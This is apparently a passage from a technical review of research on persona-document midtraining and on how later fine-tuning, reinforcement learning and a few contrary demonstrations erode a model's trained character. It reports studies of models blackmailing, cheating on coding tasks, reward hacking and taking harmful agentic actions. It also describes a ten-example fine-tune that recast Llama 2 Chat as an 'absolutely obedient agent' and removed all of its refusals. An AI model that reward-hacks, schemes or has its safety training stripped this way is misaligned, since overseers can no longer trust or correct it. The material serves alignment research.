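Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues in which the demonstrations show an assistant that likes cream cheese. One set of documents connects this taste to affordability, and another connects it to enthusiasm for America. If documents shape what a model learns from the demonstrations, the two together should have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait score T, the extra effect is

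$$E = T_{both} - T_{demos} - T_{docs} + T_{neither}$$

If documents alone raised the score by 10 points, demonstrations alone by 5, and both together by 25, then E would be 10. Baines and colleagues calculated E for both motives in six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. In three models, the American documents made the model more pro-American without the cream-cheese demonstrations than with them. Documents can evidently influence a model directly, but they affect how it interprets demonstrations less reliably than the ship-dispatch result suggests.

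### When a few demonstrations contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chooses a cheaper crew against the charter. The model trained on charter documents went from following the charter in 90% of cases to following it in 13%. The full results for GLM-4.5-Air put that fall in context:

| Demonstrations | Charter documents | General text only |
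|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% |
| 2% favour the charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% |

In the control column, those 164 demonstrations raised the figure from 37% to 77% when they favoured the charter, which is most of the effect that 190 million tokens of documents had achieved.

A simple calculation suggests why. Let p be the probability that the model follows the charter when the motives disagree. An ambiguous demonstration has the same loss whatever p is, because both motives give the right answer. If a demonstrations favour the charter and b favour profit, the part of the loss that depends on p is

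$$L(p) = -a\log p - b\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = a/(a + b). In the contaminated data a is 0 and b is 164, so the loss is lowest when the model never follows the charter. The contrary demonstrations make up 2% of the whole set but 100% of the demonstrations that distinguish the motives. The other 8,028 provide no resistance.

This makes the result less surprising, but it is just as important for developers, because most demonstrations for a product will be ambiguous about its character and the few that aren't could easily determine it. If Osier's chat data contained 10,000 file-management examples, 200 careless ones might be enough to cancel its rule, unless other examples clearly showed Osier asking first. When Baines and colleagues tried a mixture with 80% ambiguous demonstrations and 10% favouring each motive, it removed most of the documents' effect. This fits the formula's prediction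 that p would move towards one half.

Larger amounts of charter text gave little protection. Even after a billion tokens, the contaminated model followed the charter in only 17% of cases. The effect of the profit documents was more durable. When 2% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and the charter's crew in 38%, compared with 9% and 77% for the control. Baines and colleagues say the preference reversed in both directions, but by these figures the profit model's preference did not reverse. The profit model was also the only one in the study that strongly resisted contrary demonstrations.

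The change barely showed in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed the contaminated and uncontaminated charter models on the charter's clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed similar problems from ordinary life, such as breaking a tie between two equally qualified nurses. They also asked the models to choose between following a rule and making more money. The two models scored about the same on all of these, and both still endorsed the charter. Someone who interviewed Osier about its values after such training would probably not notice any change.

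The contaminated model had also become sensitive to price. On average, the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. When Baines and colleagues varied this ratio, the uncontaminated model kept following the charter as its crew became more expensive, while the contaminated model abandoned the charter much more often. In tests on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, adding a reminder to follow the charter, mentioned by name, didn't noticeably help charter-trained models, but putting all the charter's rules in the prompt did.

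A second experiment concerned more realistic misconduct. Li and colleagues had reported that documents about a model's specification make it fairly robust to demonstrations that violate the specification. Baines and colleagues repeated this with about 10,000 demonstrations, replacing some of the good answers with bad ones, and measured how often the models took harmful actions in agentic scenarios. These are the rates for Qwen2.5-32B:

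| Share of bad demonstrations | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

With 20% bad demonstrations, the model trained on documents reached 67%, the same rate as before it was trained on the specification. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its starting rate of 51% only when 80% of the demonstrations were bad. In both models, training on documents lowered the rate at every share of bad demonstrations tested.

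The documents gave more protection here than in the dispatch task, as expected when 98% of the demonstrations support the specification instead of being ambiguous. But harmful actions rose by 25 points, although the formula would predict very little change from 2% of bad examples. The test scenarios differed from the training questions, and a few bad examples may have a disproportionate effect in unfamiliar situations.

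Li and colleagues' own curve was flatter. Baines and colleagues think this is because it starts at about 50% harmful actions with no bad demonstrations, which left little room for the rate to rise. But elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues give a rate of 5% for that condition, and Baines and colleagues measured 3.3% when they tested the released model. The steeper curve is therefore probably the better guide.

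### Rules that no demonstration covers

Developers also hope that documents will teach rules that are missing from the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals. Both appeared throughout the documents, but neither determined the outcome of any demonstration. All the demonstrations in this experiment favoured the charter, so none contradicted these two clauses.

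The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. When a clause missing from the demonstrations decided the case, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain is substantial for GLM-4.5-Air, the larger model, but Osier would need to follow a rule more than about half the time to protect invoices reliably.

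Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that applied the two missing clauses to particular crews with an equal amount of general description, and the gain shrank in both models. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, they removed worked examples of every clause and used ambiguous demonstrations. The model followed the charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% for the control.

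The team used a second invented world, Python 4, to measure the same rules before and after training on demonstrations. Python 4 is a fictional version of the programming language Python, with a made-up history and strange rules. The demonstrations covered four of the rules, including ending every line in two semicolons and numbering list items from one. Another four appeared only in the documents, including writing AND in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers.

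After midtraining and general chat training, the models trained on 256 or 1,024 examples, nine tenths of them Python 4 solutions and the rest chat. The test problems each called for a particular rule. The figures show how often the models used it, averaged over four rules:

| Model | Demonstrated rules, before and after 1,024 examples | Undemonstrated rules, before, after 256 and after 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
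| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 25% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 59% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 68% → 50% |

As the models got better at the demonstrated rules, they used the undemonstrated ones less. Gemma 4 31B's use of the new operator for multiplying lists fell from 98% of the relevant problems to 9% after 1,024 examples. In another version of the same model, however, use of capital AND rose from 23% to 56%, even though no demonstration contained it. The documents still had some effect in every case, since control models used the undemonstrated rules on almost none of the problems.

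This looks more like passive forgetting than overwriting, because the solutions didn't break the undemonstrated rules. But the solutions never used those rules either, so the models may have learned to write programs without them. On larger coding problems, the models usually found a workaround, such as multiplying two tables with ordinary loops. The experiment measures whether a model uses a rule in its code, not whether it can state the rule.

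Models don't always forget plain facts in this way. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the question stage seems to have caused little forgetting of the Wikipedia articles. That stage trained the model to retrieve facts from articles, which the test also required. The Python 4 examples, by contrast, gave the models practice at only half of the rules. How much document knowledge a model loses during instruction tuning may depend a good deal on whether the tuning makes it use that kind of knowledge.

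### After reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues found that their documents had larger and more common effects after RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour than after SFT. They suggest this is because RL uses the model's own answers and so tends to strengthen tendencies the model already has. It could therefore remove less of what the documents taught than SFT on other people's answers. The documents about an honest Claude still reduced cheating after that RL. In Anthropic's later work, the benefit of constitutional documents also lasted through harmlessness RL.

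The effect Hu and colleagues found was still much weaker after realistic RL than after a minimal version that rewarded only correct formatting. They ran SFT and RL separately, and expect the usual practice of running both in sequence to remove more of the effect.

One side experiment suggests that documents can still influence a model even when tests after SFT show no effect. After SFT for helpfulness, models trained on the different documents all rarely reasoned about maximizing their reward. They then went through RL in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

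Baines and colleagues tried RL on the dispatch task with Gemma 4 26B. They needed a model that could already reason, so they added the weight changes from training on the charter documents to Google's finished assistant. The RL cases were all ambiguous, meaning the model could earn full reward by following either motive. Without written reasoning, the charter model followed the charter only 8 points more often than the control, and both mostly chose the cheaper crew. When SFT on ambiguous cases replaced RL, the charter model's advantage was 34 points according to the main text, although the full table of results implies 20.

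The reward didn't contradict the charter, so this isn't the kind of overwriting that the 164 demonstrations caused. Before any dispatch training, this charter model already chose the cheaper crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, by 32% to 26%. RL may have strengthened that tendency, since both choices received the same reward.

When the model reasoned before answering, it started with a moderate advantage over the control, which 256 steps of RL reduced slightly. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheaper crew.

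The Python 4 experiment gave a somewhat better result for RL. Gemma 4 31B, modified in the same way, couldn't write any working Python 4 at first, so the team gave it 512 examples before starting RL. During RL its use of the undemonstrated rules increased, whereas SFT had reduced it in the other models. But that use levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test that used Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents on a model roughly the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI mixed no other data into this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety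 training.

The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the models came out in the expected order, with good documents best and bad documents worst. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller again on questions that the documents didn't cover.
- On seven chat tests, including a blackmail scenario and compliance with OpenAI's own rules for its models, both sets of documents did as well as no documents or better. In five of the seven, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.
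- On agentic tests, which measured hidden rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models had about the same average score.

Outside the multiple-choice questions, the amount of RL made more difference than the documents did. The reasoning training didn't contradict good conduct in any obvious way, so this may be closer to passive forgetting. But OpenAI reports no agentic scores from before that training, and the documents may never have influenced behaviour in the agentic tests.

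Surprisingly, documents about bad AI helped in chat. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the model more familiar with the ways an AI can go wrong, so RL then taught it good behaviour more efficiently. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after chat training, their model trained on bad examples misbehaved less than the ordinary model, though more than the one trained on good examples. If this explanation is right, part of what lasts is knowledge of the topic rather than the character in the documents. A developer could check by training a second model on documents about an Osier that deletes without asking. If that model also became more careful, the columns about the careful Osier would deserve less credit for the first model's caution.

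In the dispatch task and in Hu and colleagues' early tests, opposite documents did have opposite effects, so familiarity can't explain everything.

### Why the results differ

The documents themselves are one likely reason. Tice and colleagues based theirs on the test questions and described many different AI systems choosing between two actions. They assembled the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question. Anthropic's constitutional documents describe one named character from many angles, and their effect on blackmail was still growing at 350 million tokens. OpenAI used about that much text and acknowledges that more text or a different mixture might work better. It also mixed no general text with its documents, whereas the constitutional documents made up only half of the mixture for the 120-billion-parameter model.

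The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model chose the bad action on nearly half of the covered questions. All three of OpenAI's models, even the one trained on bad documents, did much better than Tice and colleagues', so good documents had less to correct. Model size alone explains little. In the dispatch task, documents didn't help the smallest Gemma model and helped larger models more, but the effect still faded in OpenAI's model, which was capable.

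The effects lasted best on multiple-choice questions, which require a model to recognize good behaviour. They lasted less well when a user applied pressure, when values conflicted, or when the model had to carry out a long task. Blackmail was an exception in the 120-billion-parameter model, where the benefit survived both SFT and the mathematics training. The blackmail test may be easier than it looks if the model only needs to avoid an action that the documents have already made unattractive.

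It is harder to tell whether the timing of the documents matters. Baines and colleagues compared adding the documents in midtraining with adding them after 90% of the general chat training, and with adding the weight changes from the documents to a chat-trained model. They used a 12-billion-parameter model, only 16 million tokens of documents, and ambiguous demonstrations afterwards. This design can show whether the documents affect the model in each case, but not whether one order makes the character more resistant to later training that contradicts it.

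Baines and colleagues trained most of their models with a single random seed, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance. The drop from 90% to 13% is far too large for chance to explain, and similar drops occurred in both Gemma models that had learned from the documents. However, the dispatch task is only one simple, artificial setting. Baines and colleagues also copied public training methods, and they expect that AI companies have better ones.

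## Is the lost knowledge or skill erased, or only unused?

A model that no longer follows its documents may have lost what they taught, or may still have it in its weights without using it. Users see the same failure in both cases, but the remedies differ. If chat training erased Osier's rule, the developer has to teach it again, with all the variety of the original documents. If the rule is only unused, a better prompt or ten good demonstrations might bring it back, perhaps along with other rules they don't cover.

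### Four tests

The easiest test is to prompt the model in the format it learned from. For example, the tester gives it the opening of a magazine column, "Before it clears a drive, Osier", and lets it continue. If it writes "asks for approval", the fact is still in the weights, even if it doesn't show in chat. But the fact may be stored in a form the model can use only when writing columns. Allen-Zhu and Li's staged model similarly could complete facts in a biography but couldn't give them in answer to a question.

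A model's failure to complete a sentence it learned doesn't prove that the fact was erased. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small language model facts about invented people using fixed sentence patterns, then trained it on new people with the same patterns. The model soon failed to complete the old sentences, even in their original wording. Later it completed many of them again, although it had seen no old facts in the meantime.

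A tester can also look at the probabilities of different answers, because the text the model writes shows only the top one. Suppose that before chat training, the model continued "When a user wants a file gone, Osier" with "asks" at a probability of 0.60 and "deletes" at 0.05. After chat training, "helps" has 0.90, "asks" 0.036 and "deletes" 0.003. The model will now rarely write "asks", but "asks" is still 12 times as likely as "deletes".

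Such scores can mislead when the scored answer is short. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove reasoning skill that a model had gained through RL. It reports that the updates made full worked solutions less probable but short final answers more probable, so scoring only the final answers would have suggested that the skill had grown. An unchanged MMLU score is similarly misleading when instruction following has collapsed.

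Relearning speed is a more demanding test. Hermann Ebbinghaus used it on his own memory in the 1880s, and psychologists call the result savings:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{again}}{n_{first}}$$

Here $n_{first}$ is the amount of training a new learner needs, and $n_{again}$ is the amount needed by a learner that once knew the material. If a model that never saw the Osier documents needs 400 demonstrations to follow the rule reliably, and a model that seems to have forgotten them needs 40, the savings are 90%. The weakness of this test is that demonstrations can teach the rule as well as revive it. The test is more convincing if the relearning examples leave out the behavior being measured. If ten demonstrations about deleting files bring back a rule about renaming them, but don't produce that rule in a model that never saw the documents, the renaming rule must have survived.

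The last test is to train a simple classifier to predict the old answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Palit and colleagues note that such classifiers can often solve old tasks from the activations of networks whose outputs no longer solve them. But a classifier may find information that the rest of the model can't use, and a powerful classifier can learn the answer from its own training examples. Changing the activations and checking whether the old behaviour returns gives better evidence, though this usually requires a saved copy of the earlier model.

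### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning often changes which task a model infers from a prompt, and therefore which of its skills it uses. After fine-tuning on one task, a model tends to infer that task even from prompts that call for a different one. On this view, Osier might still be able to handle a risky deletion but treat the request as an ordinary errand. A different prompt could then restore the old behaviour.

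In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for evidence of whether a lost skill is erased or only unused. They gave a model worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that it usually failed. Then they replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, with that head's average output on correct examples. If the right answer became much more probable, the head carried information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most effective heads, and it serves as a compact record of which task the model is doing.

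Jiang and colleagues trained four chat models on sequences of tasks and compared their function vectors before and after. They conclude that the models forget mainly because they activate the wrong function, while the old functions remain in place. Some scores also recovered without help. On an object-counting test, Llama 2 7B's score fell to 67% of the original after two tasks, then rose to 122% of the original two tasks later. Limiting changes to the function vectors during training reduced forgetting. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the old functions would have survived if the vectors had changed.

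Their results also cast doubt on whether a better prompt is enough to recover what seems lost. Before the training, Llama 2 7B averaged 42.2 on four general tests without examples in the prompt and 46.6 with five examples. After training on a sequence of classification tasks, it averaged 37.7 without examples and 27.0 with five. Worked examples should make the task clearer, but after this training they lowered the score. The model may have lost some of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, in which case adding examples would not reveal what other knowledge it retained.

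### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and argue that later training often damages only the task alignment.

Their main experiment used invented biographies, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when:

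1. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people.
2. They trained it to answer questions about the same people, until its accuracy was nearly 100%.
3. They trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps.
4. They took checkpoints from throughout this training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half.

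The last step tested the model on people who were absent from the retraining data, so the model could answer correctly only if it still had the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final checkpoint. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived almost intact. But the retraining used half of the old data, so the experiment doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough.

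The well-known figure of ten examples comes from a separate test of safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat at first refused every harmful request in a public test. Zheng and colleagues trained it on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent, and its refusal rate fell to zero. They then collected ten harmful requests, had the original model write refusals, and trained the altered model on these pairs for ten passes. The refusal rate rose to about 99%.

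Ten refusals seem unlikely to have taught the model everything its original safety training covered. Still, refusing is a simple behaviour, and the ten examples demonstrated it directly. The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have scored well. An equivalent test for Osier would need to check that it still opens files and answers questions without asking for approval.

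Part of the loss may be avoidable. When Zheng and colleagues kept the model's lowest layers fixed during the new training, accuracy on the old biography questions was 44%, compared with 11% with ordinary training. Other methods that used no stored data reached 22% at most.

Palit and colleagues explain how a fact can disappear from the output so quickly and survive. They pretrained a model on two groups of people whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. Then they trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined for good. Their account has four steps:

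1. Every new fact makes answers from the second list more probable. Questions about hometowns all look alike to the model, so this change shifts its predictions for the old people too.
2. The first group's answers lose to answers from the second list, although the model still distinguishes one old person from another.
3. The model learns the new people one by one. The shared shift now gets in the way, because a normalization layer holds the size of the internal state fixed and a large shift leaves less room for individual details. Training therefore reverses much of the shift, and old answers return.
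4. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating. These erase the facts.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the model's predictions for the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. So both kinds of forgetting had happened at once. In another run, the new people's details came from both lists. The predictions had almost no common shift, and the model steadily forgot both groups of old facts from the start.

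The collapse also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model pretrained on real text. The model recovered its recall of facts it already knew when the new training covered invented people with randomly assigned details, but not when it covered real products and their makers. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift kept helping and training never reversed it. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model and could be restored by removing the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results come from one model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

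Chat training probably resembles the case of the products. Doing what the user asks straight away is useful in nearly every conversation, so nothing in the training should weaken that tendency. Osier's rule could therefore stay hidden throughout chat training, and a developer shouldn't expect more of the same training to bring it back.

### Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

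If forgetting is often a change in how the model uses its knowledge, a measure of behavioural change might predict it better than how far the weights have moved. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose KL divergence, which InstructReplay uses as its penalty, but they measure it on the new task.

Suppose Osier reports a finished job with either "Done" or "Finished", and originally uses "Done" with probability 0.8. A new task accepts both words. RL that rewards success can leave these probabilities unchanged, in which case the divergence from the original model is zero. SFT on demonstrations that use "Finished" nine times in ten instead moves the probability of "Done" to 0.1. The divergence is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Both models do the task perfectly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original.

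Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using either RL or SFT with many settings. When RL and SFT models performed equally well on the new task, the RL models had forgotten less. With both methods, models that diverged more from the original model on the new task tended to forget more. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

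Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting more closely in a small image network. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and was then trained only on digits. Any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image, so many solutions were equally correct. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations for 52% to 55%. When they calculated the correct labels that required the least divergence and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL.

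The choice of training answers matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. In the chemistry task, a version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL. This supports Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the effects of documents survive RL better than SFT because RL trains on the model's own answers.

The rule is less reliable when the new training consists of documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained finished assistants on invented news passages and on biomedical texts. For two of the assistants they measured the correlation between divergence on the training domain and forgetting, where +1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly:

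| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation was calculated from only six trained models, so any of them could be due to chance. The correlations give a developer little reason to rely on the rule for persona documents, though they don't refute it.

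*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely reason for the difference. It proves that the KL divergence in an old task's own contexts limits how far reward on that task can fall. Staying close to the original on new data therefore protects the old task only if the two kinds of data are similar enough, and a magazine column is not very similar to a user's request. In the experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, a KL penalty during training on the news passages left Qwen 2.5 7B with an IFEval score of 69.8%, compared with 65.8% without the penalty and 80.7% originally. The penalty slightly lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B. Osier's developer should therefore measure the divergence on saved conversations rather than on the columns.

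Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the more post-training had raised an assistant's score on a test, the more training on documents tended to lower it, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3 8B. On one reasoning test, the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 56.5 and the assistant 47.4, and training the assistant on news raised its score to 53.9. They take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning on documents pushes an assistant back towards its pretrained behaviour.

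That fits the idea that documents make the model infer that its task is to continue a text. But undoing the weight changes from post-training would produce the same scores, so a relearning test is still necessary. A return to the base model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5, below its base model's 27.4.

### Why penalties and replay act differently on old facts

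KL divergence measures changes in behaviour, but many older methods against forgetting penalize changes in the weights. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, explain mathematically why such penalties protect facts poorly. They analyse a single-layer model that stores, for each pair of tokens, a number for how strongly one token, such as part of a name, supports the other as the answer. Training on new text moves these numbers towards values that depend only on that text.

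A typical penalty adds a cost for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its old value $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = L_{new} + \frac{k}{2}\sum_i \omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The factor $\omega_i$ is an estimate of how important the weight was to the old material, and k sets the overall strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that this slows the journey without changing the destination. Strictly, a strong enough penalty does change it. Take a single weight that starts at 0 and would move to 1 if the new loss, $(\theta-1)^2/2$, were the only influence. With the penalty it stops at

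$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + k\omega}$$

If kω is 0.01, the weight still reaches 0.99. If kω is 1, it stops at 0.5, but then the model has learned only half of the new change. Wang and colleagues' conclusion depends on their argument that the penalty can preserve an old fact only if every weight that fact depends on counts as important, which they don't expect in practice.

Replay changes the destination because it changes the data. With a replay share of r, the model moves towards a mixture:

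$$p_{end} = r\,p_{old} + (1-r)\,p_{new}$$

Suppose the Osier documents always continue "Before deleting, it" with "asks", and later articles about other software always continue the same words with "warns". Without replay, the probability of "asks" goes to zero, and with 10% replay it settles at 0.10. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds the same result for SFT in a different simplified model, where the share of old behaviour that survives equals the share of old samples in the data.

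A probability of 0.10 wouldn't usually be enough to make Osier ask. The model also needs a clue that separates the cases, such as the name Osier in the text. In the theory, the numbers attached to a token change only when that token appears. Training on chat data that never mention Osier would therefore change the associations of common words like "delete" but not those of the name. Including the name in a conversation might then bring back a rule that the model otherwise ignores. In a real network, tokens share weights, so this protection would be weaker.

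Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on biographies with Pythia-160M, a small multi-layer model. A penalty slowed the early forgetting but did not change the final recall of old facts, while replay preserved a substantial part of that recall. They measured recall but not relearning, so some of the facts that looked lost may still have been in the model. That could help explain why their theory predicts complete forgetting when Zheng and colleagues could still recover 96%. Zheng and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, which may have left their model far from the endpoint that the theory describes.

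### Knowing the character and acting on it

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. A character includes both facts, such as the content of Osier's rule, and a tendency to act on them. Later training can change the tendency while leaving the facts intact, so recall is weak evidence that a character has survived. Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatch model learned to choose by price from a few contrary demonstrations but still endorsed its charter, so it would pass any of the four tests that asked only about the charter's content.

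A developer would have to adapt these tests to measure conduct. For the likelihood test, the developer could give the model a conversation about a full disk and compare the probabilities of two complete responses, one that lists the files and one that calls the delete function. For the relearning test, the developer could train the model on demonstrations of half of Osier's rules, measure its conduct under the other half, and compare it with a control model never trained on the documents. The forgotten Python 4 rules would suit this design well. If retraining on two of them brought back the other two, the models had kept the rules but stopped using them.

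Overwriting is the better explanation for the contaminated dispatch model, because the model could fit the contrary demonstrations only by changing how it chose. If it had merely misjudged the task, naming the charter in the prompt should have helped, but it hardly did in a related test. Putting every rule in the prompt worked better, but this supplies the content again, so it can't show whether the old tendency survived.

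Relearning would be hard to interpret here too. A few favourable demonstrations also worked well on the control model, which was not trained on charter documents, so if the same number restored the contaminated model, they might have taught it the behaviour from scratch. Recovery would be evidence of surviving knowledge only if the contaminated model recovered faster than the control, or also recovered clauses missing from the demonstrations.

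Real loss is also more likely when the new data compete with the old for the same answers. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, old facts whose answers came from the same list as the new ones suffered little from the sudden collapse but eroded steadily, and removing the shared shift barely helped them. Marek and colleagues found that very small models can also run out of capacity. Osier's rule is at risk of the same steady erosion, because general chat data train the model to respond to many requests. If some of those responses delete files without asking, ten corrective examples may restore the rule for a while, but the next round of training on the same data will remove it again.

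## Which data to replay, and how much

Researchers usually report the amount of replay as one percentage of the training, but the same run can have several such percentages, depending on what they count.

### What a replay share counts

Suppose the documents about Osier come to 20.5 million tokens, the size of Apollo's standard run. To reach a replay share of r, the developer needs

$$T_{replay} = \frac{r}{1-r}\,T_{new}$$

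A replay share of 10% takes about 2.3 million replay tokens, 30% takes 8.8 million, and 50% takes 20.5 million, which doubles the length of the run. If the developer can't lengthen the run, replay text has to take the place of some of the documents. With the total fixed at 20.5 million tokens, a 30% share leaves only 14.4 million tokens about Osier. If the model reads the documents three times and the replay text once, 2.3 million replay tokens make up less than 4% of the run instead of 10%.

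Counting examples gives different figures. Apollo's 20.5 million tokens are about 9,600 documents. Suppose the developer pairs each document with one saved conversation of 500 tokens, in which a user pastes in a long email thread and Osier answers in 50 tokens. The loss covers every token of the documents but only Osier's replies in the conversations:

| What the developer counts | Documents | Conversations | Replay share |
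|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 9,600 | 9,600 | 50% |
| All tokens | 20.5 million | 4.8 million | 19% |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | 20.5 million | 0.48 million | 2.3% |

For the replies to make up 10% of the trained tokens, the developer would need about 45,600 such conversations. That is 22.8 million tokens of chat, more than the documents contain. If the replies were 400 tokens long, about 5,700 conversations would be enough.

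The last row applies if the program averages the loss over all trained tokens. Some programs first average within each example, so a 50-token reply counts as much as a 2,000-token column and replay has half the weight. A multiplier on the replay loss, like the one in InstructReplay, also changes the balance. A developer who copies a published share without checking these details could end up with a very different mixture.

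### What each kind of replay protects

Adding general web text to the document training helps a model keep its broad knowledge and discourages it from mentioning Osier in every context. Adding ordinary chat data preserves assistant skills such as following instructions, ending replies and calling tools. In a later chat stage, a developer can replay the persona documents to preserve the character.

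Replaying web text has the most evidence behind it, though most of that evidence concerns knowledge. Fewer studies have tested chat data, but their results are strong. Replaying a finished assistant's own chat answers prevented most of the drop in IFEval scores in experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Thinking Machines, and ordinary SFT data seem to have preserved tool use in Google DeepMind's work. Web text is probably a poor substitute for chat data in preserving these abilities, because replaying unprompted text did much less to protect IFEval scores.

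There is very little evidence on replaying persona documents during chat training. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar by mixing their Wikipedia articles back into the question stage. It didn't help, but their model had stored those articles badly in the first place. A 5% share of documents would be manageable, since a chat stage with 100 million trained tokens would need 5.3 million tokens of them, about a quarter of Osier's corpus. However, a large share could interfere with the skills the chat stage is supposed to teach. Replay also seems unlikely to help much against contrary demonstrations, which easily overrode the charter documents in the ship-dispatch task.

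The closest evidence comes from replaying conversations. In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on safety conversations and then on code, creative writing and mathematics. When replayed earlier data made up 10% of the later training, the final model refused 59% of harmful requests. With 30%, it refused 67%, but its compliance with harmless requests fell from 89% to 86%. Replay can therefore help preserve behavior the model learned earlier. However, the safety conversations were demonstrations in the same format as the test, and replaying documents might not work as well.

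### Keeping the persona out of unrelated answers

A model that has read thousands of texts about Osier may start to mention Osier when someone asks for a soup recipe. To prevent this, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing the documents with an equal number of tokens of ordinary web text and beginning every document with a special tag. The tag is excluded from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it.

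Suppose half of the training texts are about Osier. Without a tag, nothing at the start of a text shows whether it is about Osier, so the model lowers its loss by giving Osier a probability of about one half. With a tag, it can learn to make that probability close to one after the tag and close to zero without it. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so Osier should rarely come up in them unprompted.

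Apollo dropped the tag because it wanted its models to use the implanted facts during tasks, and dropping it seemed to make the facts more available in every context. It left out the web text in some experiments for a similar reason. Apollo advises including web text if the implanted fact should be subtle, and considering leaving it out if the model has to use the fact actively. The risk of leaving it out is that the model may more easily recognize a false fact as false.

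Apollo gives no figures for these comparisons, and it was studying how models act on false beliefs, not building a product. Osier's developer wants the character to apply in every conversation, so tying it to a tag that users will never type makes little sense. Web text still seems worthwhile, because most requests have nothing to do with deleting files and Osier shouldn't respond to them by lecturing users about its rules.

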